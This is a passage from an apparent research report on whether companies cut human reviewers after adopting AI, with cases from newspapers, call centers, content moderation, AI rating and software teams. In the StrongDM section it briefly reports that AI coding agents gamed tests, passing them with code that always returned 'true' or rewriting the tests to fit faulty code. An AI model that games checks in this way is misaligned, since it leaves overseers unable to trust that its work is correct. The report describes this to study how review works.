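McClatchy had financial reasons to cut staff. Its executives told staff that revenue was down $34 million from a year earlier, according to What's New in Publishing, citing reporting by the journalist Mark Keierleber. *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* (Patton, 2026) reports that, according to a memo announcing the September layoffs, consumer revenue had fallen 41 percent and spending on local news had stayed flat. An anonymous person close to the decision told the New York Times that the layoffs were about business performance rather than AI.

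But when the Idaho union formally asked for information about the layoffs, McClatchy replied that inability to pay wages was not the reason, according to Mills Rodrigo. This does not necessarily contradict the revenue figures, because a company can lose revenue and still pay its staff. McClatchy may also have had a legal reason for the reply, because under US labor law, an employer that claims in bargaining that it can't afford to pay may have to show the union its accounts.

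McClatchy also had a legal reason to deny that AI caused the layoffs, since its contract in Idaho and Washington bars it from using AI to replace staff. Clark, who was laid off, told Columbia Journalism Review that the union would go to arbitration if AI took over the lost work. Politico's union had already gone to arbitration over its own AI rules. The Sacramento Bee's contract is weaker because it bars only layoffs that result directly from AI. Blaming AI could help the unions win jobs back, so neither side's account is strong evidence of McClatchy's motive.

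On November 6, McClatchy executives presented Project Catalyst, a plan to rebuild the company around AI. The chief operating officer, Jeff Dorsey, said that it would automate "non-core as well as core functions" and provide cash to keep the business afloat, according to *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026). The company was already using AI in legal review, so its automation extended to checking as well as production.

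Debt was another source of pressure. Joe Settineri, the chief financial officer, said at the same meeting that debt payments consumed much of the company's profitability (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs*). An AI system drafted that article and Abu-Fadel edited it, so the article is itself an example of AI production with human review.

McClatchy's published work could help distinguish between the two explanations, but the evidence so far is mixed. The Miami Herald and Tacoma's News Tribune each lost its city hall reporter, and one would expect a shortage of money to leave such gaps in coverage. But McClatchy also launched four lifestyle websites with AI-generated articles, and an outside estimate, based on imprecise detection software, put the AI share of articles in its newspapers at up to 20 percent. The company also said, apparently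 before the September layoffs, that it had 35 more reporter positions than a year earlier, which doesn't fit a simple account of AI steadily replacing reporters.

### A team of 60 reduced to one editor

*AI took their jobs. Now they get paid to make it sound human* (Thomas Germain, BBC, 2024) describes a widely reported case in commercial copywriting in which AI replaced writers in stages. Benjamin Miller (a pseudonym), an editor, led more than 60 writers and editors who produced promotional articles for a technology company.

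In 2023, the company began using AI to generate outlines from headlines. Writers turned the outlines into articles, and Miller did the final edit. A few months later, the company had ChatGPT write whole articles and dismissed most of the team. The few who remained edited the AI's drafts. By 2024, the company had dismissed them too, and Miller was editing alone. He later went to work for Undetectable AI, whose software makes AI writing harder to identify.

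By the time Miller worked alone, the company had replaced all its writers but kept one editor, so it had cut review by a smaller proportion than production. The case therefore fails the headcount test. Whether it meets the review intensity test depends on how many of the original 60 were editors and how many articles the company kept publishing.

Miller said he had to edit AI text more heavily than his writers' text, although the corrections were repetitive. Much of the work was removing awkward or overly formal language. An editor who spends most of his time making text sound human has less time to check whether it is true, so he could catch a smaller share of errors even if editing time per article stayed the same.

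### Errors that got past editors, and errors that no editor saw

CNET, a technology news site, began publishing AI-written explainers about personal finance in late 2022. Human editors reviewed them before publication. After other journalists found mistakes, CNET audited all 77 articles in January 2023 and corrected 41. One article had stated that $10,000 in an account paying 3 percent interest would earn $10,300 in a year, when it would earn $300. CNET's editor in chief, Connie Guglielmo, said that only a small number of the articles needed substantial correction and that others had minor problems, such as incomplete company names.

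The audit shows that human review left many errors in place, but it does not give the editors' detection rate. Editors who left 50 errors would have caught 17 percent if the drafts had contained 60, and 90 percent if the drafts had contained 500. The audit also does not show that CNET had reduced the time its editors spent on each article. CNET responded by pausing the AI articles, which is a third option besides keeping or cutting review.

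In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times distributed a summer supplement with a list of 15 recommended books. Ten of them did not exist, though the list attributed them to real authors. A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list and hadn't checked it. King Features, a company that sells content to newspapers, had supplied the supplement. The newspaper's editors did not review it because the Sun-Times assumed that King Features had.

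According to a company spokesman, the newspaper had not traditionally reviewed such supplements, because it trusted the publishers that supplied them. So although about a fifth of its staff had taken buyouts two months earlier, a larger editing staff might have missed the error too. AI made this old gap in review riskier, since a supplier's writer could now produce convincing descriptions of imaginary books in minutes.

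The New York Times made a similar error in an article about Canadian politics. A reporter used an AI tool that turned a summary of a politician's views into a quotation, and the Times published it as his words. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the Times said in its correction that the reporter should have checked the tool's output. A later editor could easily have missed the error, because an invented quotation looks like any other unless the editor asks for its source.

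### Cutting editors with and without AI

Few publishers have linked AI to editing jobs as openly as Bild, Germany's best-selling newspaper. In June 2023 it told staff that it would part with colleagues whose tasks AI or automated processes could perform. The notice, which the Guardian and German newspapers reported, listed editors and proofreaders among the roles that would no longer exist in their current form. This is direct evidence that a publisher expected AI to replace reviewers, but it doesn't show that AI did so. Bild was also shrinking its network of regional editions to save money, so a count of its layoffs would include jobs lost for either reason.

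In 2017, five years before the release of ChatGPT, The New York Times made one of the best-known cuts to editing. It eliminated its separate copy desk and planned to reduce the number of copy editors from more than 100 to about 50. One group of editors had shaped stories and another had checked them, and the Times now combined the two roles. Managers said that the savings would help pay for more reporters, so the Times was moving money from review to production.

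The 2017 cut shows why the timing of a layoff is weak evidence about its cause. If a newspaper made the same cut today while introducing an AI writing tool, many people would blame the tool. Publishers already saw copy editing as a place to save money, and AI gives them another reason to cut it. Either reason could explain why the Texas Tribune laid off its copy desk in 2023.

Cleveland's Plain Dealer is among the outlets that let reporters concentrate on reporting while AI does more of the writing, according to TheWrap. Its editor, Chris Quinn, said in early 2026 that reporters gather the facts, a rewrite desk uses AI to turn their material into a draft, and editors and the original reporter check it before publication. Quinn said this gave the reporters involved the equivalent of an extra workday each week.

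By Quinn's account, AI replaced a task rather than a person, and some of the time it saved could go to reporting and checking. The reporter can also compare the draft with what a source said, which an editor who did not do the reporting cannot do. McClatchy's reporters had the same advantage in the Swalwell case and still missed an error. However, they had written a full story and then had to check further versions of it, whereas the Cleveland reporters no longer have to write those articles. Quinn was also describing his own system, and McClatchy's managers likewise said that people check everything in theirs. A comparison of correction rates would be better evidence than either description.

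The Telegraph, a British newspaper, cut jobs in 2026, but it is unclear what role AI played or what share of the lost jobs were in editing, so the case supports neither side.

### Which cases reach the press

The Statesman case shows that a newspaper can lose most of its editors within three months of a contract that requires human review, and the CNET case shows that articles approved by a human editor can still have a high rate of error. These cases don't show how common such events are, because newsworthy events are not a random sample.

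Press reports tend to overrepresent publishers that make deep cuts to editing, because layoffs are more newsworthy than editors keeping their jobs. Suppose that 1,000 publishers adopt AI and 100 of them make deep cuts to editing. If the press reports on 50 of those 100 and 10 of the other 900, then 83 percent of the published cases will involve deep cuts, although only 10 percent of the publishers made them. Press reports also overrepresent failures of review, even at publishers where it usually works, because an error that an editor catches before publication produces no story.

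Unions also affect which cases become public. The deleted contract sentence, the company's reply about wages and the detailed layoff counts at McClatchy became public at least partly through unions. Companies without unions may cut more reviewers because no contract restrains them, or they may have had fewer to begin with. Either way, outsiders are less likely to hear about it. Cuts to freelance editing are even harder to observe, because a publisher can stop sending freelancers work without laying anyone off.

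A chain like McClatchy could provide better evidence without a large study by publishing, for each newspaper, the number of reporters and editors before and after it introduced the tool, the number of articles, the time spent checking them, and the corrections that followed. Because the newspapers share an owner, comparing those that used the tool heavily with those that hardly used it would remove some of the financial differences found between separate companies. The comparison would still have to account for the possibility that the newspapers in the most trouble adopted the tool most eagerly.

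## Case reports from customer service and content moderation

Companies that replace support agents with AI often publish figures when they announce the change but seldom say what happened to the people who checked the agents' work. The best-known cases, at Klarna, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Salesforce, are therefore better evidence about production than about review. Content moderators and the contractors who rate AI answers are easier to track because most or all of their job is review. However, the companies that dismissed them may have had reasons unrelated to AI.

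### Who checks a support agent's work

Quality analysts often share the checking with team leaders, who each supervise a group of agents, listen to some of their calls and coach them. Senior agents handle cases escalated by customers or first-line agents and correct earlier mistakes, but only those that somebody has noticed.

The consultancy COPC surveyed more than 900 executives in late 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT. According to COPC's *Contact Center Quality Assurance* (2022), an outsourced call center typically had two quality staff and six team leaders for every 100 agents. Dismissing all the quality staff would therefore cut a typical center's workforce by only about 2 percent. In 52 percent of organizations, quality teams and team leaders shared the checking, and in 14 percent team leaders did it alone.

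Estimates of how much these people checked vary. Analysts commonly score 1 or 2 percent of conversations, according to TELUS Digital, which sells software for scoring them. Call Centre Helper's *What's the Best Sample Size for Quality Scoring?* recommends five or six calls per agent, because calls often last 10 to 15 minutes and larger samples add little. But Simply Contact's *AI Quality Assurance for Contact Centers* cites a 2024 survey of 500 British managers in which only 53 percent said they assessed 30 percent of calls or fewer. Some of the managers who reported higher shares were probably counting calls scored by software.

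Most centers in the COPC survey picked calls for review at random. A small random sample gives a fair picture of average performance, but it will usually miss the worst calls. Checks on written replies are also weaker than checks on phone calls. ContactBabel's *The 2026 UK Contact Centre Decision-Makers' Guide* (2026), a survey of 215 managers, found that among centers that check emails, 33 percent considered the checks ineffective and 20 percent very effective. Chatbots answer mostly in writing, so companies have brought in AI where their checks on human workers were already weakest.

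### When AI scores every conversation

Automated scoring best supports the view that a company can check more with fewer checkers. At Empower, an American retirement-plan provider, an AI system increased the number of calls checked twentyfold, according to AWS, the Amazon business that helped build it.

A hypothetical center with 100 agents shows how large the gain could be. Each agent takes 600 calls a month, and 2 percent of calls contain a serious error. Two analysts listen to five calls per agent and catch 80 percent of the errors in them. An AI reviewer scores every call, but it catches only half the errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of good calls.

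| | Analysts' random sample | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Calls checked | 500 | 60,000 |
| Serious errors in those calls | 10 | 1,200 |
| Errors caught | 8 | 600 |
| Good calls wrongly flagged | Not counted | 2,940 |

The AI reviewer catches 75 times as many errors despite its lower detection rate, but five out of six of its flags are wrong, so a person has to check them. At 12 minutes per call, listening to all 3,540 flagged calls would take about 700 hours a month, more than twice the two analysts' working time. They could listen to 500 flagged calls in the time their old sample took and find about 68 serious errors instead of eight. If the center dismissed one analyst and the other listened to 250 flagged calls, that analyst would still find 34.

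In this example, a company that halves its human checking catches four times as many errors. But the analysts would never hear the 600 errors that the AI reviewer missed, so the center would still need to check a small random sample to detect such misses. It would also need people to settle disputed scores. In tests by Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, adding the agent's past scores to the transcript changed the verdict in up to 16.4 percent of cases, and telling the models to be fair helped only modestly.

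There is less evidence on whether companies then dismiss their analysts. McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care* estimates that automation could cut the cost of quality checks by more than half while making scores more accurate. Savings that large would be hard to achieve without cutting staff, but the estimate comes from McKinsey's early projects and isn't a count of jobs. TELUS Digital reports that automated scoring at its parent company freed over 30 percent of supervisors' administrative time, which they spent on coaching. Simply Contact, which runs support centers for other companies, advises against using AI review to cut quality staff.

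As of early 2026, most large British centers still had dedicated checkers. In the ContactBabel survey, 78 percent of large operations had a specialized quality team, and 64 percent had a compliance team that evaluated calls. ContactBabel concludes that software is good at showing where to look, but that experienced analysts are often still needed to interpret what it finds. A software vendor sponsored the chapter, and ContactBabel did not ask whether the teams had shrunk. In COPC's 2021 survey, 86 percent of organizations had a quality team, but the difference does not show a decline because COPC surveyed centers of all sizes around the world.

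Companies had also used software to analyze calls for years and still employed analysts. In 2021, 79 percent of the executives COPC surveyed used speech analytics, which searches recordings for words or patterns. Generative AI can complete more of an analyst's score sheet than those tools could, so it is a closer substitute for the analyst.

### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, introduced a support assistant built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. In its first month the assistant handled 2.3 million chats, two-thirds of the total, according to Customer Experience Dive. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said it did the work of 700 employees. Finextra reports that Klarna had reduced its workforce from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year by not replacing people who left, and that Siemiatkowski hoped to reach 2,000.

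In May 2025, he told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organizing customer service and that quality had fallen as a result (Fortune, 2025). His account fits the theoretical prediction that managers notice the savings from a cut before the losses.

Klarna then began hiring people to answer customers, on a modest scale. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a pilot in which agents log in and work remotely, much as Uber drivers do. Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna employed through outsourcing companies, which means many of the new jobs would replace existing ones. The assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries. Klarna told Fortune it remained "AI-first" and was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring these freelance agents. Siemiatkowski later said the change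 did not mean mass rehiring, according to ITPro.

The assistant's share of the work may have grown since. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that by early 2026 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, though Sacra is an investment research site and a weak source for the figure.

Klarna's reversal restored staff who answer customers, and Siemiatkowski promised that customers could always reach a person, but the reversal wasn't a decision to check more of the assistant's answers. Press accounts give no figures for Klarna's quality analysts, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it cut them, kept them or hired more. The closest thing to a published error rate is a 25 percent drop in repeat issues since the assistant's launch, which could reflect solved problems or customers giving up.

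### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" to answer calls. These were half of the 90 job cuts it announced at the time, according to Broker Daily's *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (2025). The bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but staff reported rising workloads, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

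The bank's figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week seems too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. If each person works 38 hours a week, those calls would fill all their time only if each took 51 minutes. At the 10 to 15 minutes that Call Centre Helper considers common, they would account for 9 to 13 jobs. Staff also spend time on other tasks and waiting between calls, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

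In August, the bank reversed the decision and told Information Age that it had been wrong to declare the jobs unnecessary. It had failed to "adequately consider all relevant business considerations," according to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*. The bank let the 45 workers choose whether to keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave.

These workers answered calls, and the bank has published nothing on its quality analysts. But according to National Technology News' *CommBank reverses plans to replace call centre roles with AI*, the union said the bank was offering overtime and directing team leaders to answer calls. Team leaders can't check other people's calls while taking their own, so if the union is right, the bank's shortage of agents reduced its review intensity. A count of dismissals would not include this reduction.

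### Salesforce's 4,000 support jobs

Salesforce, an American software company, made a far larger cut. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that he had reduced support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads," according to VCPost's *Salesforce Workforce Shrinks as Marc Benioff Credits AI for Handling Support Calls* (2025). He credited Agentforce, the company's own AI agent product, and called Salesforce its "customer zero." Salesforce sells Agentforce to other companies, so he had a commercial reason to credit it.

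The reduction also did not mean 4,000 layoffs. Benioff described it as rebalancing, and in a 2026 account of its staff's experiences, Salesforce describes support engineers who moved to other work. One took a job in contract renewals. Another now passes customers' feedback to product designers, which is a form of review. One person's experience doesn't show how many made such a move, though.

Salesforce's remaining support staff may have as much time for each customer as before. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* reports that AI had handled about 1.5 million conversations and people about the same number. If the total had not changed, 5,000 people were handling half the conversations that 9,000 used to, or 10 percent fewer each. However, the cases that AI passes on are probably harder than average, so they may need more than the extra time.

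Benioff gave no separate figure for quality analysts. If Salesforce had the same proportion of analysts as a typical outsourced call center, its 9,000 support staff would have included about 180. The reported reduction would still have been about 4,000 whether Salesforce dismissed all of them or none.

### Wrong answers that no employee checked

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

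A tribunal in British Columbia ruled in Moffatt's favor in February 2024. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on the linked page, which in effect left the customer to review the chatbot's answer. The tribunal rejected both arguments and held that customers need not check one part of a company's website against another.

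Moffatt's award came to about C$812 with interest and fees, which is a weak financial reason to hire reviewers. If having a person approve each answer cost C$3, and that person caught every such error, review would pay for itself only if more than one chat in 270 led to an award of that size. Few customers would spend more than a year pursuing such a small claim.

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, lost customers within hours of a similar error. In April 2025, some users found that the program logged them out when they switched between computers. One emailed support, and an AI system called "Sam" replied that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. Cursor had no such policy. Other users read about the reply online and announced they were canceling. Cursor co-founder Michael Truell apologized and blamed the logouts on a change meant to improve security. He said Cursor would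 label AI replies to support emails from then on, which warns customers but doesn't add a human reviewer.

Neither case shows that a company cut review, because there is no sign that anyone had ever approved these answers in advance. Human support agents also answer customers without prior approval and get policies wrong. But they can ask a team leader when they are unsure, and they usually make a mistake with one customer at a time. A chatbot missing the same information may repeat the mistake to everyone who asks. The Air Canada case also provides little evidence about generative AI, since it began before the release of ChatGPT and the airline never told the tribunal how its chatbot worked.

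A company could have a person approve every chatbot reply, but that would use up much of the time the chatbot saves. Checking only replies about refunds or account rules would cost less and might have prevented both errors.

### TikTok's moderators

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, often after the posts are already public. In 2025, TikTok planned to close its moderation team of about 150 people in Berlin and pass the work to AI and outside contractors. The team went on strike that July with the support of the union ver.di. Strikers said they had trained the software that was replacing them.

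In August, TikTok told moderators in London that hundreds of jobs were at risk. The company said it was concentrating the work in fewer places, using more AI, and moving some moderation to other European offices and to contractors. London staff had been about to vote on whether to have a union represent them, and union officials accused TikTok of trying to prevent the vote.

TikTok's users make the videos, so the company has no production staff to compare with the moderators, and only the review intensity test applies. The company cut its own reviewers in both cities, but part of the work went to other people, who may cost less or be less familiar with local language and politics. The total change in human checking is unknown without the number of contractors and the time they spend on each video.

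TikTok defended its use of AI by saying that automated systems carried out more than 85 percent of its removals. That figure measures the software's share of removals, not the share of harmful videos it catches. If software removes 85 harmful videos, moderators remove 15 and both miss another 100, the software has made 85 percent of the removals but caught only 42.5 percent of the harmful videos. If a platform dismissed its moderators, the software's share of removals could rise just because people were finding less. TikTok also said that automation had greatly reduced the number of graphic videos its moderators had to watch, which benefits them and is a reason to use AI apart from cost.

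### Google's contract raters

Google pays outside companies to have people rate, rewrite and test the answers of its AI products, including the Gemini chatbot and the AI summaries in its search results. GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, began hiring "super raters" for this work in 2023. Their number reached as many as 2,000, many with advanced degrees. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025), an account of an investigation by the magazine Wired, reports that more than 200 contractors on the project lost their jobs without warning in August 2025. AFP puts the number at almost 250 and dates the dismissals to September.

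Wired reported on internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to train a Google system that could rate answers automatically. Some raters feared that they were training their own replacement. In a survey of 160 American data workers for Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 36 percent also thought that they were training AI to do their jobs.

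The documents are evidence of a plan to automate review, but they don't establish that the automated rater was ready by August or that it took over the work of the people who left. The number dismissed was roughly a tenth of the peak number of super raters, so most of the human rating could have continued.

GlobalLogic told one rater, Andrew Lauzon, that the reason for the dismissals was a "ramp-down on the project." Workers suspected retaliation, since some raters had complained about pay and tried to form a union. GlobalLogic's own super raters earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through subcontractors earned $18 to $22 for the same work. Months earlier, in February 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union had filed a federal complaint accusing GlobalLogic of illegally restricting discussion of pay and firing a worker for starting such conversations, according to Fortune (2025). In response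 to the dismissals, Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions.

Google has also played down the raters' influence. In a statement quoted by Futurism, it said they help measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models." By that description, raters resemble a call center's quality analysts, and the first effect of cutting their number would be poorer information about quality.

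Raters who keep their jobs can also be given less time for each task. Many of the workers in the Communications Workers of America's survey had a target time for each task, and more than half of those said the target was often too short to do the task accurately. The survey is only suggestive about GlobalLogic, because the union campaigns for better conditions in this industry and the survey covered workers at several companies.

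### xAI's annotators

In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed at least 500 workers who helped train its chatbot, Grok, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025), citing Business Insider. They belonged to the company's largest team, which labeled and categorized raw data (Deccan Chronicle, *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators*). Much of that work is producing training material rather than reviewing, so the case fits the question less well than Google's.

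The company told staff it was reducing its team of generalist "AI tutors" and announced that it would increase its team of specialists tenfold. It did not say that AI had replaced the generalists. A company might reasonably make this change as its model improves, because a generalist can no longer spot the mistakes that remain in, say, a medical answer. Economists who expect AI to raise the value of expert judgment would predict the same change.

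A tenfold increase in specialists would make up for the 500 dismissals only if xAI already had at least about 56. In June 2026, an article on an investor website, *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026), reported that xAI had paused hiring for the specialist team. If that is correct, the company made all the dismissals but stopped hiring the replacements less than a year later.

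## Case reports from software

TikTok's moderators and Google's raters did little except review. Software companies split the checking among testers, programmers who review each other's code and, at some companies, people who must approve a product before release, so a company can drop one check and keep the others. The evidence that software companies are reading less of their code closely, or handing the checking to machines, is stronger than the evidence that they are dismissing testers because of AI. Meta is the clearest case of a company cutting reviewers and citing automation as the reason. Its reviewers assessed the risks of new products before release.

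### How Microsoft gave up separate testers

Microsoft abolished its main testing job in 2014, eight years before the release of ChatGPT. Gergely, who worked there as a programmer, writes in *How Microsoft does Quality Assurance (QA)* that until then the company commonly had one "software development engineer in test" for every two developers. These testers could write code. They built automated tests, tried features by hand and suggested unusual cases the developers hadn't considered.

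Separate testing slowed down Gergely's team at Skype, which Microsoft owned. A developer would hand over a finished feature, hear a day later that it had a bug, and might go back and forth with the tester several times. His next team wanted to release a new version every day, so it quietly asked its three testers to write features as well and made its six developers responsible for testing their own code. Other web teams did much the same, and in mid-2014 Microsoft retired the testing role across the company. That July it announced 18,000 layoffs. Most were in its Nokia phone business, and the rest included many testers. The testers who stayed became ordinary software engineers.

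Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from insiders who liked the change. Gergely writes that his team became much more productive and that, as far as he can gather, the wider transition went fine. Brian Harry, a senior Microsoft engineer, described in 2017 how his group had thrown out tens of thousands of tests, written over eight years, that took most of a day to run. Developers replaced them with smaller, faster ones. Harry reported better quality, but neither he nor Gergely gives defect rates from before and after the change, so developers may have caught fewer errors and fixed them sooner.

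Some checking moved to after release. Gergely's team built systems to monitor the product while customers were using it. In Microsoft's *Not a tester any more*, the writer, a former tester, had stopped writing tests and signing off on releases and worked instead on telemetry, the data that running software sends back about its own behavior. Finding bugs late is tolerable on a website that engineers can repair within the hour, but it is riskier in an operating system on other people's computers, so Gergely makes an exception for Windows.

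A company can have reasons to eliminate reviewers that have nothing to do with AI, as Microsoft did, and as the New York Times did when it closed its copy desk three years later. Microsoft's precedent is less reassuring when AI writes the code, because its developers were testing programs they had written themselves and presumably understood. A programmer who submits an AI system's work may be reading it for the first time.

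### Plans to automate game testing

Video game publishers still employ many people to play unfinished games and report what breaks. In November 2025, the Japanese publisher Square Enix set a goal of having AI handle 70 percent of its quality assurance (QA) and debugging before 2028, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Square Enix says it wants generative AI to be doing 70%*. A joint team of more than ten people from the company and a University of Tokyo laboratory is developing the technology. Outlook Respawn's *Square Enix to Automate 70% of QA With AI by 2027* (2025) traces the target to a progress report on the company's business plan. Square Enix published the report with its half-year results, so the audience included investors, who tend to like efficiency targets.

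PC Gamer commented that Square Enix would find it hard to meet the target without laying off most of its testers. Whether that is true depends on how much time the automated tasks take now. Suppose a publisher has 100 testers and automates 70 percent of their tasks. If those tasks take up 70 percent of the testers' time, the publisher needs 30 people for the remaining work. If they are mostly quick, repetitive checks that take up 40 percent of the time, it needs 60, plus enough people to sort the AI's real bug reports from its false ones. The publisher might also keep all 100 and test its games more thoroughly. Square Enix's target is evidence that a publisher wants machines to do most of its testing, but the effect on testers' jobs will be unclear until the company reports what it did with them.

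Completed layoffs are hard to use for a different reason. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the payments company Block cut about 4,000 people, nearly half its workforce, in February 2026, and that its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, explicitly credited AI. Some of the 4,000 may well have been testers, but a company-wide total doesn't show whether Block cut a larger or smaller share of its testers than of its developers, which the headcount test requires.

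People who sell testing tools expect the tester's job to survive in another form. Shubha Govil of Sauce Labs, a testing company, argues in DevOps Paradox's *Will AI Replace QA Testers?* (2026) that no company can test everything, so someone must still decide which functions can't be allowed to fail. She says that the amount of new code has risen tenfold "in many places" while quality has declined, but she offers no data, and her company benefits if customers believe it. Govil also says that businesses in regulated industries, where one bug can cost billions, are moving their checks earlier. Liability theory would predict this, since those businesses pay for more of the harm their errors cause.

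### StrongDM's ban on human code review

The security software company StrongDM set up an AI team in July 2025. The team's rules forbid people to write or review code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes what the team does instead. McCarthy is StrongDM's chief technology officer and one of the team's three founders.

The team began with ordinary automated tests, but its AI agents soon found ways to pass them without writing correct code. An agent could pass a narrow test with a program that always returned "true," or it could rewrite the test to match faulty code. The team responded with "scenarios," which describe what a user is trying to do from start to finish, and often kept them separate from the code. It also built imitations of Slack, Google Docs and other outside services that its software connects to, so the software can run through thousands of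 scenarios an hour without disturbing the real services. An AI model judges the outcomes, and the team calculates what it calls satisfaction, the share of runs that would probably have satisfied the user.

Satisfaction measures only how the software performs in the listed scenarios. If 970 of 1,000 runs succeed, the score is 97 percent, even if the software has a flaw that lets former employees log in and no scenario includes a former employee. A programmer reading the code might notice the missing check, though programmers miss such things too. McCarthy gives no figures for defects that reached customers, so nobody can compare his team's method with human review on the outcome that matters most.

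The motive does not seem to be saving money on checking. McCarthy suggests that a team should spend at least $1,000 a day on AI usage for each human engineer, or about $250,000 over a working year. That covers writing code as well as testing it, but it still fits Catalini and colleagues' prediction that some firms will spend more on verification and less on reviewers.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that this approach upends the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that regulators are unprepared for it. When one programmer writes a change and another approves it, both can later be asked to explain their thinking, whereas people at StrongDM could at most be asked why a scenario was missing.

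The practice looks unusual so far. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that, in the projects it covers, most changes by AI agents had a recorded review by the month in which McCarthy published his account. McCarthy does list several other companies that are building similar systems. Willison (2026), a software developer who saw the team's work before McCarthy described it publicly, connects it with the "dark factory," programmer Dan Shapiro's name for development in which nobody looks at the code. StrongDM's AI team had no reviewers to dismiss, because it adopted its hands-off coding rule in the first hour of its first day. The case is therefore not evidence of whether companies cut existing review staff, but the team did design its process so that people spend no time reading each change.

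### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon reportedly added human checks after a series of failures. The first change followed an incident in December 2025 that affected Cost Explorer, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem without intervening. Amazon denied that AI had caused the outage, but said it had introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" (the ability to change systems that customers are using), according to The Stack. The company did not specify who counted as a peer, or whether the rule covered access by AI agents as well as people.

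In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, including one that kept customers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. The Financial Times then reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change. The Decoder points out that Amazon had always had code review, so only the special approval for AI-assisted work would have been new.

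Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no new approval rules for engineers using AI tools, and in its own public statement it called reports of such rules false. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. If that is right, reviewing AI-written code more carefully would not have prevented the incidents.

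Internal documents obtained by reporters support a narrower account. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president for the site's infrastructure, wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of its retail business. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes this as a 90-day reset covering about 335 systems whose failure can directly affect customers. An early version of a document for the March meeting also listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in the incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times. Amazon could have slowed changes to its critical systems without requiring senior approval of AI-assisted work, so its denial and Treadwell's memo may both be accurate. On this account, Amazon temporarily increased checking on a limited set of systems, which is roughly the best policy under the economic theory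 for a company that can tell its risky changes from its safe ones.

A sign-off rule would also have taken a lot of time to follow properly. If a senior engineer had to approve five AI-assisted changes a week from each of six juniors, at 20 minutes per change, the reviews would take ten hours a week. Roytburg notes that Amazon had laid off about 30,000 corporate employees in the months before the outages. The first 14,000 were mostly middle managers, so the total doesn't show whether the company had fewer senior engineers to review changes.

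Eric Brandwine, a vice president in Amazon's security division, doubts that more human approval is the answer. He said in June that keeping a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard," because people are inconsistent and stop paying attention, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. His point is about the quality of approvals, so it applies equally to companies that add them and companies that already have them.

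The way a company measures its programmers can make inattention worse. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo to Amazon's engineers, Terkowitz (2026) calls counts of code changes and reviews deeply flawed measures, maintains that they correlate well with results for now, and warns against turning such measures into targets. A programmer whose manager rewards the number of reviews can do best by approving changes without reading them.

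### More to read in the same hours

According to Jarmak, review capacity in large organizations was scarce even before AI agents began to propose changes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI doubled the number of changes for reviewers. When that happens, reviewers can either read each change in half the time or let some changes wait.

Waiting time therefore helps to show how a team has responded. If the volume of changes doubles while the number of reviewers and their hours stay the same, a growing queue suggests that reviewers are still reading carefully, and a short one suggests that they are not. The growing share of approvals without comment at He and colleagues' company suggests less careful reading, but it isn't conclusive, because a reviewer may also have nothing to say about a change that is correct or that an AI has already reviewed.

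Programmers may also have less uninterrupted time to read code. ActivTrak, which sells employee-monitoring software, analyzed 164,000 workers and found that time spent on email and messaging more than doubled after they adopted AI tools, while time for focused work fell by 9 percent. These are a vendor's figures for workers in general, and they don't separate the effect of AI from other changes in the same period. But interruptions do make careful code review harder.

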